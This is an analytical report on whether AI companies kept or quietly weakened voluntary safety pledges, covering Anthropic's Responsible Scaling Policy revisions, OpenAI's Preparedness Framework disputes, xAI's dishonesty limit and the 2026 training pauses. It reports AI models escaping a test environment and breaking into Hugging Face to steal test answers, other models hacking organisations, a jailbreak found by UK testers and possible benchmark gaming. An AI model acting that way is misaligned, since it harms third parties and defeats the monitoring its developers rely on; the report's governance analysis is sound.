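Anthropic did make one decision that was inconvenient for it. In May 2025, it applied its stricter ASL-3 protections, a set of safeguards against theft and misuse, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. According to Karnofsky, more than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. So Anthropic accepted the duty while the evidence was ambiguous, although the protections were achievable and did not force it to stop developing new models.

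Karnofsky's answer to the pressure was to separate risk assessment from any automatic duty to pause, and version 3.0 of the policy did so in February 2026. People should find it easier to report a high risk if the report doesn't oblige the company to stop. But after a frank report, the same managers who felt the pressure decide whether to continue.

### Pauses and a shelved model in 2026

Competition does not always win. OpenAI and Anthropic held things back several times in the second half of 2026, usually after incidents that had already embarrassed them. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists some of these incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations. For each decision, the table shows what came just before it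 separately from any earlier promise that might have required it.

| Decision | What came just before | Earlier promise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and puts its largest planned run on hold (August) | The Hugging Face break-in and early signs that its Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattack ability | In part: the threshold belongs to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
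| Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments for several weeks (August) | Its disclosure of the three break-ins | No specific one evident |
| OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers (September) | Its finding that Astra had reached the Critical threshold | Yes: the same framework |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models for 11 days (September) | A research model got limited internet access | No specific one evident |
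| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Concerns among its own researchers about unauthorised behaviour | Arguably the Seoul promise not to deploy a model with insufficiently mitigated risks |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining by at least six weeks (announced in November) | No incident, according to Amodei | Only its own recent promises to slow down |

The restriction on Astra is the best evidence that a safety framework can hurt a developer commercially. OpenAI defined the Critical threshold in advance, concluded that the model had reached it, and gave up some of the product's commercial value. But after the Hugging Face break-in, a finding that its newest model was not especially dangerous would have been less believable and hard to defend, so OpenAI had less to gain from one. It might have reached the same conclusion without the incident, but there is no way to tell from this case.

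The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is different because the concerns came from inside the company, before that model had failed publicly. It suggests that a developer may hold back a product when its own researchers object. But OpenAI made the decision about a week after the September incident with the research model, when another failure would have been especially damaging, and it could still sell the earlier Astra.

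OpenAI resumed the paused training on 1 October, after teams of AI agents had attacked its defences and it had fixed the flaws they found, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

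Anthropic's delay is the least tied to a particular incident. Amodei said on the day of the listing that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, but the October prospectus had already mentioned a delay, so that promise can't have caused it. He had called for a slower pace in September. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, although Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every developer. The shorter wait fits the race model, in which a team can accept a bigger delay if its rivals must accept it too.

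All the completed pauses lasted weeks, and Anthropic kept releasing products until shortly before it announced its delay. A developer would have lost far more under the duty that Karnofsky feared, a halt of perhaps several years while competitors carried on. No developer has yet accepted anything close to that, with or without a pledge.

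## Have AI companies broken safety pledges without saying so?

The public learned of the 2026 pauses because the companies announced them. But most of developers' promises concern work done out of public view, such as testing models and guarding their weights. An outsider checking whether developers keep these promises usually has to start with what they publish about themselves.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored companies on the eight promises of 2023. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for public evidence on each. They covered 16 companies, the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The average score was 52 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per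 cent.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The body of the paper also gives an average of 22.9 per cent, which can't be right. Only five companies scored anything, and none met more than two of the three indicators, so the average could not exceed 21 per cent.)

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that the company had kept the promise, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight promises, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security details private. The study also used only documents that the companies had released by the end of 2024, and excluded leaks and press reports. It could therefore show that a company had said nothing, but couldn't detect a hidden violation.

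High scores can also be misleading. The companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that don't make audio or image models satisfied the indicators automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was doing something else that worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

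Two members of the team independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76 per cent. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the promises. If two researchers with the same documents and scoring rules disagree about a quarter of the time, a company and its critics will probably disagree more often. To show that a company broke a pledge, a critic needs a more specific promise and conduct that contradicts it.

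### Evading, ignoring or changing the rules

The Midas Project, a group that campaigns to hold AI companies to their promises, collects cases of this kind. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher sorts the group's cases by whether the company evaded a rule by interpreting it so that it didn't apply, ignored the rule, or changed it. In the main example of a rule change, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and announced the change.

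These categories describe what a company did to its rule but don't show whether it hid anything, since a company can evade a rule in a published document or ignore one in private. The group also wants stricter regulation and uses the cases to argue for it, so it has a reason to see violations where a neutral reader would see unclear wording. Its reports are useful mainly for the documents and company replies they collect, which readers can judge for themselves.

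In the cases below, a breach counts as established if the company admits it or the documents leave no reasonable doubt. It counts as disputed if the main facts are known but the two sides read the promise differently, and as unproven if an essential fact is missing.

### Computing power and early access

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team for "superalignment", research on how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised this work 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to this share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved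 the team.

That summer Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. He presented this as the pledge of the previous July, but the original had been for one research problem, so he seems to have revised the pledge without saying so. "Safety efforts" could include work that OpenAI needs to do anyway before it can sell a product, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests.

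Leike's complaint makes it credible that the team was short of computing power in its first year, but a breach of the whole promise is still unproven. OpenAI has never published how much computing power the team received, and the promise's four-year period runs until July 2027. The company's computing power has also grown so much since 2023 that a fifth of what it had then would now be a small part of the total, so it could have kept the literal promise late by using only that small part. That would have done little for the team, which no longer exists.

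A second early dispute concerns the United Kingdom. At the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that governments and AI companies had agreed to work together on testing new models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not given Britain's new AI Safety Institute pre-release access to their models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out.

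Here the two sides can dispute whether there was a promise. Sunak spoke of an agreement, but no company had signed terms stating which models the institute would see, how long before release, or with how much access. A developer could say that it had agreed to cooperate in principle and was still working out how. The press reports establish that access was slow to arrive, but whether this was a breach is disputed.

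Access later became more common. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, records that the institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) and its American counterpart both received the model early. In about ten hours, the British testers found a single message that, given many attempts, got past the safeguards on most of the prohibited requests they tried. OpenAI published this result, although the 2023 announcement included no requirement to do so.

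### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI missed its own deadline for publishing a safety framework under the Seoul commitments. According to Gallagher, it released a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version only in August, six months late. Anyone could compare the dates. The delay is well established, and it was an open breach from the start.

The August version contained an unusually precise rule. According to Gallagher, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. One week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. Gallagher reports that xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

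The Midas Project classifies this as ignoring the rules. xAI's reply makes it a dispute over what the rule covers, though xAI's case is weak. The rule as Gallagher describes it covers models in general, and a company that wanted an exception for coding models could have written one the week before. She also argues that dishonesty matters more in a model that carries out tasks on its own, as coding models often do, because a false report about its work can hide a serious error. However, a test based on questions and conversation may be a poor measure of how a model behaves when it writes software. That would be a good reason to choose a different test for coding models, but not to release this model with no limit at all.

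Neither side disputes the numbers, only whether xAI's exception was legitimate. The Midas Project made the accusation and is also the source for xAI's response, so its account should be read with some caution. Going by that account, the evidence for a breach is stronger than in any of the other disputed cases, because a number fell outside a limit that xAI had set for itself.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 per cent, just inside the limit. A company that trained its model to be more honest until it passed would get such a result, and so would one that trained its model to do well on the test without becoming more honest elsewhere. The score alone can't show which happened.

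### Which model did Google test?

On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer before it answers. The update scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, up from 31.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its Frontier Safety Framework to carry out evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any such evaluations.

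A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a document describing the model and its tests. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model, and that the public had therefore been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

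The inference is plausible, but the score doesn't prove it, because longer reasoning can raise a model's results considerably without any change to the underlying model. The framework's promise covers any material increase in performance, whichever model is underneath, and a score that more than doubles on a difficult test looks like such an increase. Google's first answer, even if true, therefore did not address whether the promise applied.

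Google's second answer might conceal a broken promise. The promise, as Gallagher quotes it, is to carry out evaluations, but she had asked whether Google had published them. If Google ran suitable tests before 12 February and kept the results to itself, it may have complied. If it ran them afterwards, or ran only minor ones, it broke the promise and gave a misleading reply. The breach is unproven because only Google knows which tests it ran and when. For the same reason, this accusation comes closest to covert non-compliance of all those about testing.

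### What a "High" rating required of OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity. The dispute that followed is about one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The row defines High capability, describes the harm that could result, and lists the safeguards OpenAI requires.

| Part of the row | What it contains |
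|---|---|
| Definition of High | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| Possible harm | More attacks, on a larger scale; also, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that bypasses OpenAI's controls could undermine its handling of all other risks |
| Safeguards | Stronger security, protection against misuse, and safeguards "against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment |

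Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction. The Midas Project reads the table from top to bottom and reasons that the model was at the High level, that the safeguards for High include protection against misalignment, and that OpenAI does not appear to have had that protection in place.

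OpenAI disclosed the problem itself in a note well into the system card, writing that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy. In the same section, OpenAI conceded that its after-the-fact monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment.

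OpenAI's reading has some merit. The misalignment safeguards seem to address the second harm in the table, which depends on autonomy. Elsewhere, the framework requires a misalignment report for any model that combines long-range autonomy with a High rating in any category. That rule would add little in cybersecurity if a High rating alone already triggered such safeguards. But the safeguards column lists misalignment safeguards among the requirements for a High rating without making them conditional on autonomy, and the definition of High does not include that condition either.

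Outside critics mostly sided with the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. Gallagher reported that two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

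A second objection applies even if OpenAI's reading is correct. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks done in a computer terminal. Its spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts had confirmed the results. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped international rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

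OpenAI was much more cautious about cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached High in that category either, but it applied the rating because it could not rule the capability out. If it had treated autonomy the same way, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards by its own interpretation. OpenAI used the precautionary standard only where it was ready to meet the resulting duties.

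But the critics' position could discourage cautious ratings. OpenAI could have rated the model below High, and the question would never have arisen. If a cautious rating exposes a developer to accusations and possible fines, the next developer with a borderline result has a reason to choose the lower rating. Karnofsky described the same temptation at Anthropic.

Whether OpenAI broke the rule is disputed. The rule was unclear, and OpenAI interpreted it in its own favour on the day it released the model, when it could have settled the meaning beforehand. But it did so openly, publishing its interpretation along with the facts that its critics needed. It promised to clarify the rule in a later version, and in August 2026 it was rewriting the whole framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

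### Had a model already reached the Critical level?

The next, more serious accusation concerned two OpenAI models that escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and the other was a more capable internal model. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that several safety experts argued the internal model must have reached Critical, the level above High.

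For a Critical model, OpenAI promises in the framework to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

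Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the model had crossed the threshold, because it had worked through a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. But he accepted that the first condition was open to dispute. Nobody outside the company had shown that the model could exploit the most severe flaws, such as those that give an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

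The critics have a better argument under the second condition, which does not mention severity. The models carried out a complete attack on a real company, Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack. The framework also requires a "novel" strategy and a "hardened" target, but it defines neither word in its threshold, and whether this attack met those requirements is a matter of judgement.

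OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether the models had reached Critical. A 28 July update to OpenAI's incident notice (2026) described the internal model as a research prototype that the company had never intended to release. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that "previous models", including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been assessed as High. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra, which had played no part in the attack, was the first model the company was designating as Critical.

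These statements imply that OpenAI never rated the prototype Critical, but they don't give the prototype's own rating or show whether OpenAI had fully tested it before the attack. If OpenAI had not yet evaluated the prototype, it might have passed the threshold without anyone at the company knowing, which would be a failure of testing rather than a concealed decision to carry on. The claim is unproven, and OpenAI could probably resolve much of it by publishing the prototype's test results.

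The incident also revived the February dispute, and here the critics had a stronger case. OpenAI had argued that misalignment safeguards were necessary only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated High, and the models in the attack reportedly worked on their own for days. Johnston asked where the safeguards were now.

OpenAI gave a partial answer on 18 August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which models used tools. In September, OpenAI added that, based on later tests, the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the attack. So the company had suitable safeguards for customers' use of its models but did not apply them to some of its own research.

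Even this does not settle whether OpenAI broke its promise. The framework requires misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment", and OpenAI could argue that the requirement did not cover the test where the danger appeared, because a test in a supposedly sealed environment is not a deployment.

### How many of these were hidden?

The table sets out how outsiders learned of each case and what they still don't know.

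| Case | How outsiders learned of it | What is still hidden | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20 per cent | Former staff and the press | How much computing power the team received | Possible covert non-compliance, then a quiet revision |
| Early access for the UK institute | The press | What each company had agreed to | Contested reading |
| xAI's late framework | Publication dates | Little of importance | Open breach |
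| Grok Code Fast 1 | A known test score | How xAI decided on the exception | Contested reading, close to open breach |
| Google's Deep Think | A public benchmark score and Google's replies | Which tests Google ran, and when | Contested reading, or covert non-compliance if it skipped the tests |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's own system card | The details of its judgement on autonomy | Contested reading |
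| OpenAI's internal prototype | Disclosures after the attack on Hugging Face | The prototype's rating and test history | Covert non-compliance only if OpenAI knew it was Critical |

Nobody has shown that any of these cases was a deliberate secret violation. Three could be, depending on facts that only Google or OpenAI has. In most of the others, the company's critics relied on information that was already public.

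A developer that releases a system card with every model has to put something in it, and leaving out an awkward result would create a secret that many employees know about. Publishing the result with a favourable interpretation is safer. Like a favourable test result, that interpretation lets the company skip the safeguard without facing the consequences of open withdrawal or having a violation to conceal. OpenAI's reading of its framework attracted a few days of criticism and some legal risk. The damage would have been much greater if the company had hidden the gap and an employee had revealed it in June.

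This excuse works only if the promise is vague enough to be read in more than one way. xAI made the most precise promise of the group, a limit on dishonesty, and gave the least convincing excuse for exceeding it.

### Why successful concealment is missing

As with treaties, undetected violations are missing from the record, which can greatly distort it. Suppose ten developers violate a pledge openly and ten secretly, and outsiders discover one in five of the secret violations. They would then know of twelve violations, two of them secret. A researcher who counted these would conclude that one violation in six was secret, when the true share was half. To correct the figure, she would need to know the detection rate, which she can't work out from the known cases alone.

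The bias also affects which companies appear in the record. Critics mostly compare a company's published rules with its published results, so a developer that publishes both is easier to accuse. OpenAI had the highest disclosure score in Wang and colleagues' study, and it appears in more of these disputes than any other company. Apple had the lowest score and appears in none. OpenAI also releases more frontier models and attracts more attention, so disclosure can't be the whole explanation. Even so, ranking companies by the number of alleged breaches would partly penalize them for being open.

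Companies are rarely accused in public of breaking some promises because outsiders can see so little evidence either way. The 11 companies that scored zero on protecting their model weights may have excellent security or almost none. A developer that neglected this promise would probably be found out only after a theft, and perhaps not even then, since a thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place. Outsiders also see little evidence of how a company divides its computing power or supervises the models its own researchers use.

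The attack on Hugging Face gives some idea of how much the public may not see. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report on the incident revealed that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the attack. Its models had already been exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. Those escapes may not have broken any specific promise, and OpenAI may not have understood what they meant. But the public learned about them, and about the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, only because the models went on to attack another company, which noticed. Without that attack, the February dispute over a few words in a table might still be the most serious complaint on record about how OpenAI supervises its models.

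## What happened when AI companies openly weakened or dropped their pledges?

An open withdrawal is easier to study than a hidden violation, because the company publishes the old text, the new text and usually a reason. The fullest example is version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and ended the company's promise to stop developing or releasing models it could not make safe enough. Anthropic and its rivals have also weakened pledges in smaller ways, often with much less explanation.

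### A promise with a footnote

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework, in September 2023. The company grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more dangerous models, and committed to pausing whenever it could build models faster than it could put the matching safeguards in place. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment" and said it would not build or release a potentially catastrophic model unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

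The promise always had an escape clause, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how it changed from version to version. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. Version 2.0, of October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would also put significant effort into persuading the American government to regulate.

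The revision widened an emergency exception in Anthropic's policy into a competitor clause, which made every safeguard in the policy depend in principle on what rivals did. The changelog for version 2.0 describes eleven notable changes but does not mention the wider clause, which probably mattered more than most of them.

### What Anthropic dropped, kept and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks every leading developer should do. The table summarises both for each of the four capability thresholds.

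| A model that could... | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep its current ASL-3 protections or better ones | A strong argument that neither users nor thieves of the model become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than past pandemics | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses and advise policymakers | The same argument, covering well-resourced attackers |
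| Sabotage the work of those who rely on it, such as AI developers | Publish its assessment of the model's abilities, its monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that the model will not commit such sabotage |
| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test the model's aims and publish the results | A strong argument that covers hostile states, malicious employees and the model's own goals |

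Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard in the first and third rows, but it won't promise to meet the right-hand column in every case regardless of what others do. For the second and fourth rows, that column would probably require Security Level 4 on the research organisation RAND's scale, a level meant to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model's weights. Under the old policy, Anthropic presented this kind of protection as its own obligation.

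Anthropic gave up promises about future models, above all the promise to pause, but did not lower any safeguard already in place. It also stopped specifying the levels above ASL-3. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy, along with a reference to cyberattacks as an ability under assessment, without explanation. Five months later, the company disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations.

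One of the removed thresholds was close to taking effect. The old policy required Anthropic, once a model could do the work of a junior Anthropic researcher, to produce an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful aims. According to its public log (Anthropic, 2026), the company determined on 10 February 2026 that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold. But it admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with its previous definition of the next level up, which requires AI to compress two years of progress into one.

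Anthropic did publish a report on the sabotage risks of Opus 4.6 that same day, although it had determined that the policy did not require one. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks. In each report, Anthropic must estimate the overall risk and explain why it thinks the benefits justify it. If it relies largely on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the trust that oversees Anthropic's mission must approve the report.

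An outside review is required only if the report covers a model in the last row of the table and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic decides whether both conditions are met. In April it gave up some of that discretion by letting the trust request reviews and approve the reviewers.

The other addition is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on and describes as "not hard commitments". By 2 April, Anthropic had reported meeting two of them: launching its security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. These were easier goals, since a company can launch a project without getting results. Anthropic replaced the first goal with more detailed ones.

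Anthropic still commits to pausing in two narrow situations. If it has a model in the last row and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make the strong argument or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches them. Amodei has said that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the first situation may never arise if "soon" includes a few months. The second requires Anthropic to know about rivals' unreleased models and private safeguards. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals had none, but it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it is clearly ahead.

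Anthropic published all this on the day it took effect, without the notice that most treaties require. Under version 3.0, it can do the same with later changes. By July, Anthropic had reached version 3.4.

### Why Anthropic left before it had to

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) blamed a combination of three problems. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests for biological weapons risk, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. This uncertainty weakened its case for action by governments and other companies. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, some of the safeguards it might need at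 higher levels were beyond any single company. RAND considers its highest security level "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies.

Anthropic calls the underlying problem one of collective action. If one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

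The argument is plausible, but any developer can use it, since each can believe that the world is safer with itself at the frontier. Following it is also more profitable. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, but argue that a company that thinks only collective rules can work should campaign hard for them, and that Anthropic was doing less than its own reasoning required. In September, Amodei called for a slower pace and a law imposing waiting periods on every developer, which answers part of that criticism, though it came seven months after the withdrawal.

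Anthropic also said it had rejected an alternative. It had left the higher safety levels largely undefined, so it could have defined them leniently enough to comply easily. The pledge to pause would have stayed on its website, and few outsiders would have noticed the change. Anthropic wrote that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. The company deserves some credit for passing up such an easy, quiet revision, although we have only its own account of why it did so.

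### Keep the pledge, escape from it or drop it

Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) but giving only their own views, think Anthropic had three options.

| Option | Their objection or reason |
|---|---|
| Keep the pledge and pause when it could not provide the safeguards | Anthropic would fall behind and, in its own view, lose its ability to do safety research |
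| Keep the pledge and invoke the escape clause | Anthropic would have an incentive to argue that its models added little risk, even if they added a lot |
| Drop the pledge, explain why and add other measures | It is more honest than keeping a commitment that the company won't follow |

They prefer the third. They first reacted rather negatively but came to value the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. They had also thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, so they believed the world was losing less than it seemed.

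Their case against the first option depends on accepting Anthropic's view of its own importance, which they attribute to the company. It also omits a benefit they describe elsewhere in the article, that a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the danger serious and might have prompted governments to act. Karnofsky thought instead that, in the present political climate, a company that stopped alone would look deluded and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. No company has tried stopping alone, so there is no evidence either way.

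The objection to the second option also applies to the third, which weakens it. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can still justify a dangerous model by arguing that it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. It must now document that argument and get it approved, but it has the same incentive to make it. The new policy also drops the old escape clause's condition that a rival must have already passed the threshold or be about to. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is now willing to pass it first.

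The third option does have an advantage in timing. A company that invokes an escape clause does so when it has a finished model to sell, and so a strong incentive to find that the clause applies. Anthropic changed its policy before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word, so rivals and governments learned in advance that they couldn't count on a pause. The change also removed the pressure Karnofsky felt to find that models were below the thresholds. But Anthropic could have kept the pledge, published the Risk Reports and waited until it needed the escape clause, which Karnofsky conceded would not have been obviously wrong. He decided against waiting partly because he thought the old policy was already distorting the company's safety work.

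### Employees had called the pledge binding

Much of the anger concerned what Anthropic's staff had said about the policy before 2026. According to thezvi, a critic complained that the first version didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic obviously hadn't read it. Oliver Habryka, another critic, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic to the mast, like Odysseus, who had himself tied up so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

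Anthropic's defenders reply that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Karnofsky makes this point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but admits that it was easy to get the impression of a hard commitment. Hubinger maintains that he had only said where the lines were, not that they would never move. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn.

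The defence is literally correct, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic left the misunderstanding in place for more than two years. Drake Thomas, an employee who thinks version 3.0 is an improvement, gave the most candid answer. He wrote that the early text and statements by many employees, including himself, had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He said this reflected poor judgement and deserved criticism.

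Thomas also revealed that staff could read early discussions of something like version 3.0 in January 2025. According to thezvi, the board approved version 3.0 only shortly before publication. So when Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment in May 2025, people inside the company had been discussing for months whether to replace it. Anthropic couldn't announce a change it might never make, but outsiders were relying on a pledge that was less certain to last than they knew.

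It is harder to establish who was harmed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an academic, argued that Anthropic had used the pledge to recruit people who cared about safety, to dismiss critics and to promote voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas agreed that the pledge had helped somewhat with recruitment but doubted it had delayed regulation, because he believed such policies were meant to show lawmakers what worked. Karnofsky said he had seen surprisingly few specific examples of people making important plans because of the pledge.

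Several of the harshest critics didn't want Anthropic to keep its pledge. Habryka called the old policy unworkable. He thought the company was right to abandon it, given its aims, but wrong to have made the promise, and he wanted the company held accountable for breaking it. Thezvi thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep the pledge, which he considered better than silently breaking it later or changing the policy just before a release. He still concluded that the company's remaining "commitments" were only statements of intent.

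That conclusion goes a little too far, because the old policy did change what Anthropic did when compliance was difficult but possible. The company credits the policy with leading it to develop filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the ASL-3 safeguards without proof that they were necessary. The pledge failed when the burden became very large, as Downs and colleagues would have predicted for a demanding agreement with no enforcement. Thezvi promised to admit he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. In November the company postponed training for at least six weeks, although no rule required it to. That delay may be too short to count.

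Under the old system, a model that crossed a threshold would have set off an alarm. Chris Painter of METR worried that without that alarm, the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment when everyone notices.

### Smaller changes with less explanation

Version 3.0 attracted so much attention partly because Anthropic announced it as a comprehensive rewrite, but Anthropic's earlier revisions had also removed duties. In October 2024 the company reported that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it extended the interval between tests to six months. It also admitted three other shortfalls, including tests that lacked some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The breaches were small and Anthropic disclosed them itself, but it responded to several by relaxing the rule it had broken.

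Anthropic made a less conspicuous revision in March 2025. It had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, and Hubinger had cited this promise as evidence that the policy was serious. In version 2.1, Anthropic replaced it with a general promise to reconsider its thresholds, shortly before it needed its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic acknowledged dropping the original promise and explained that the thresholds no longer fell into neat levels. But in the summary on its website, it mentioned only the new promise.

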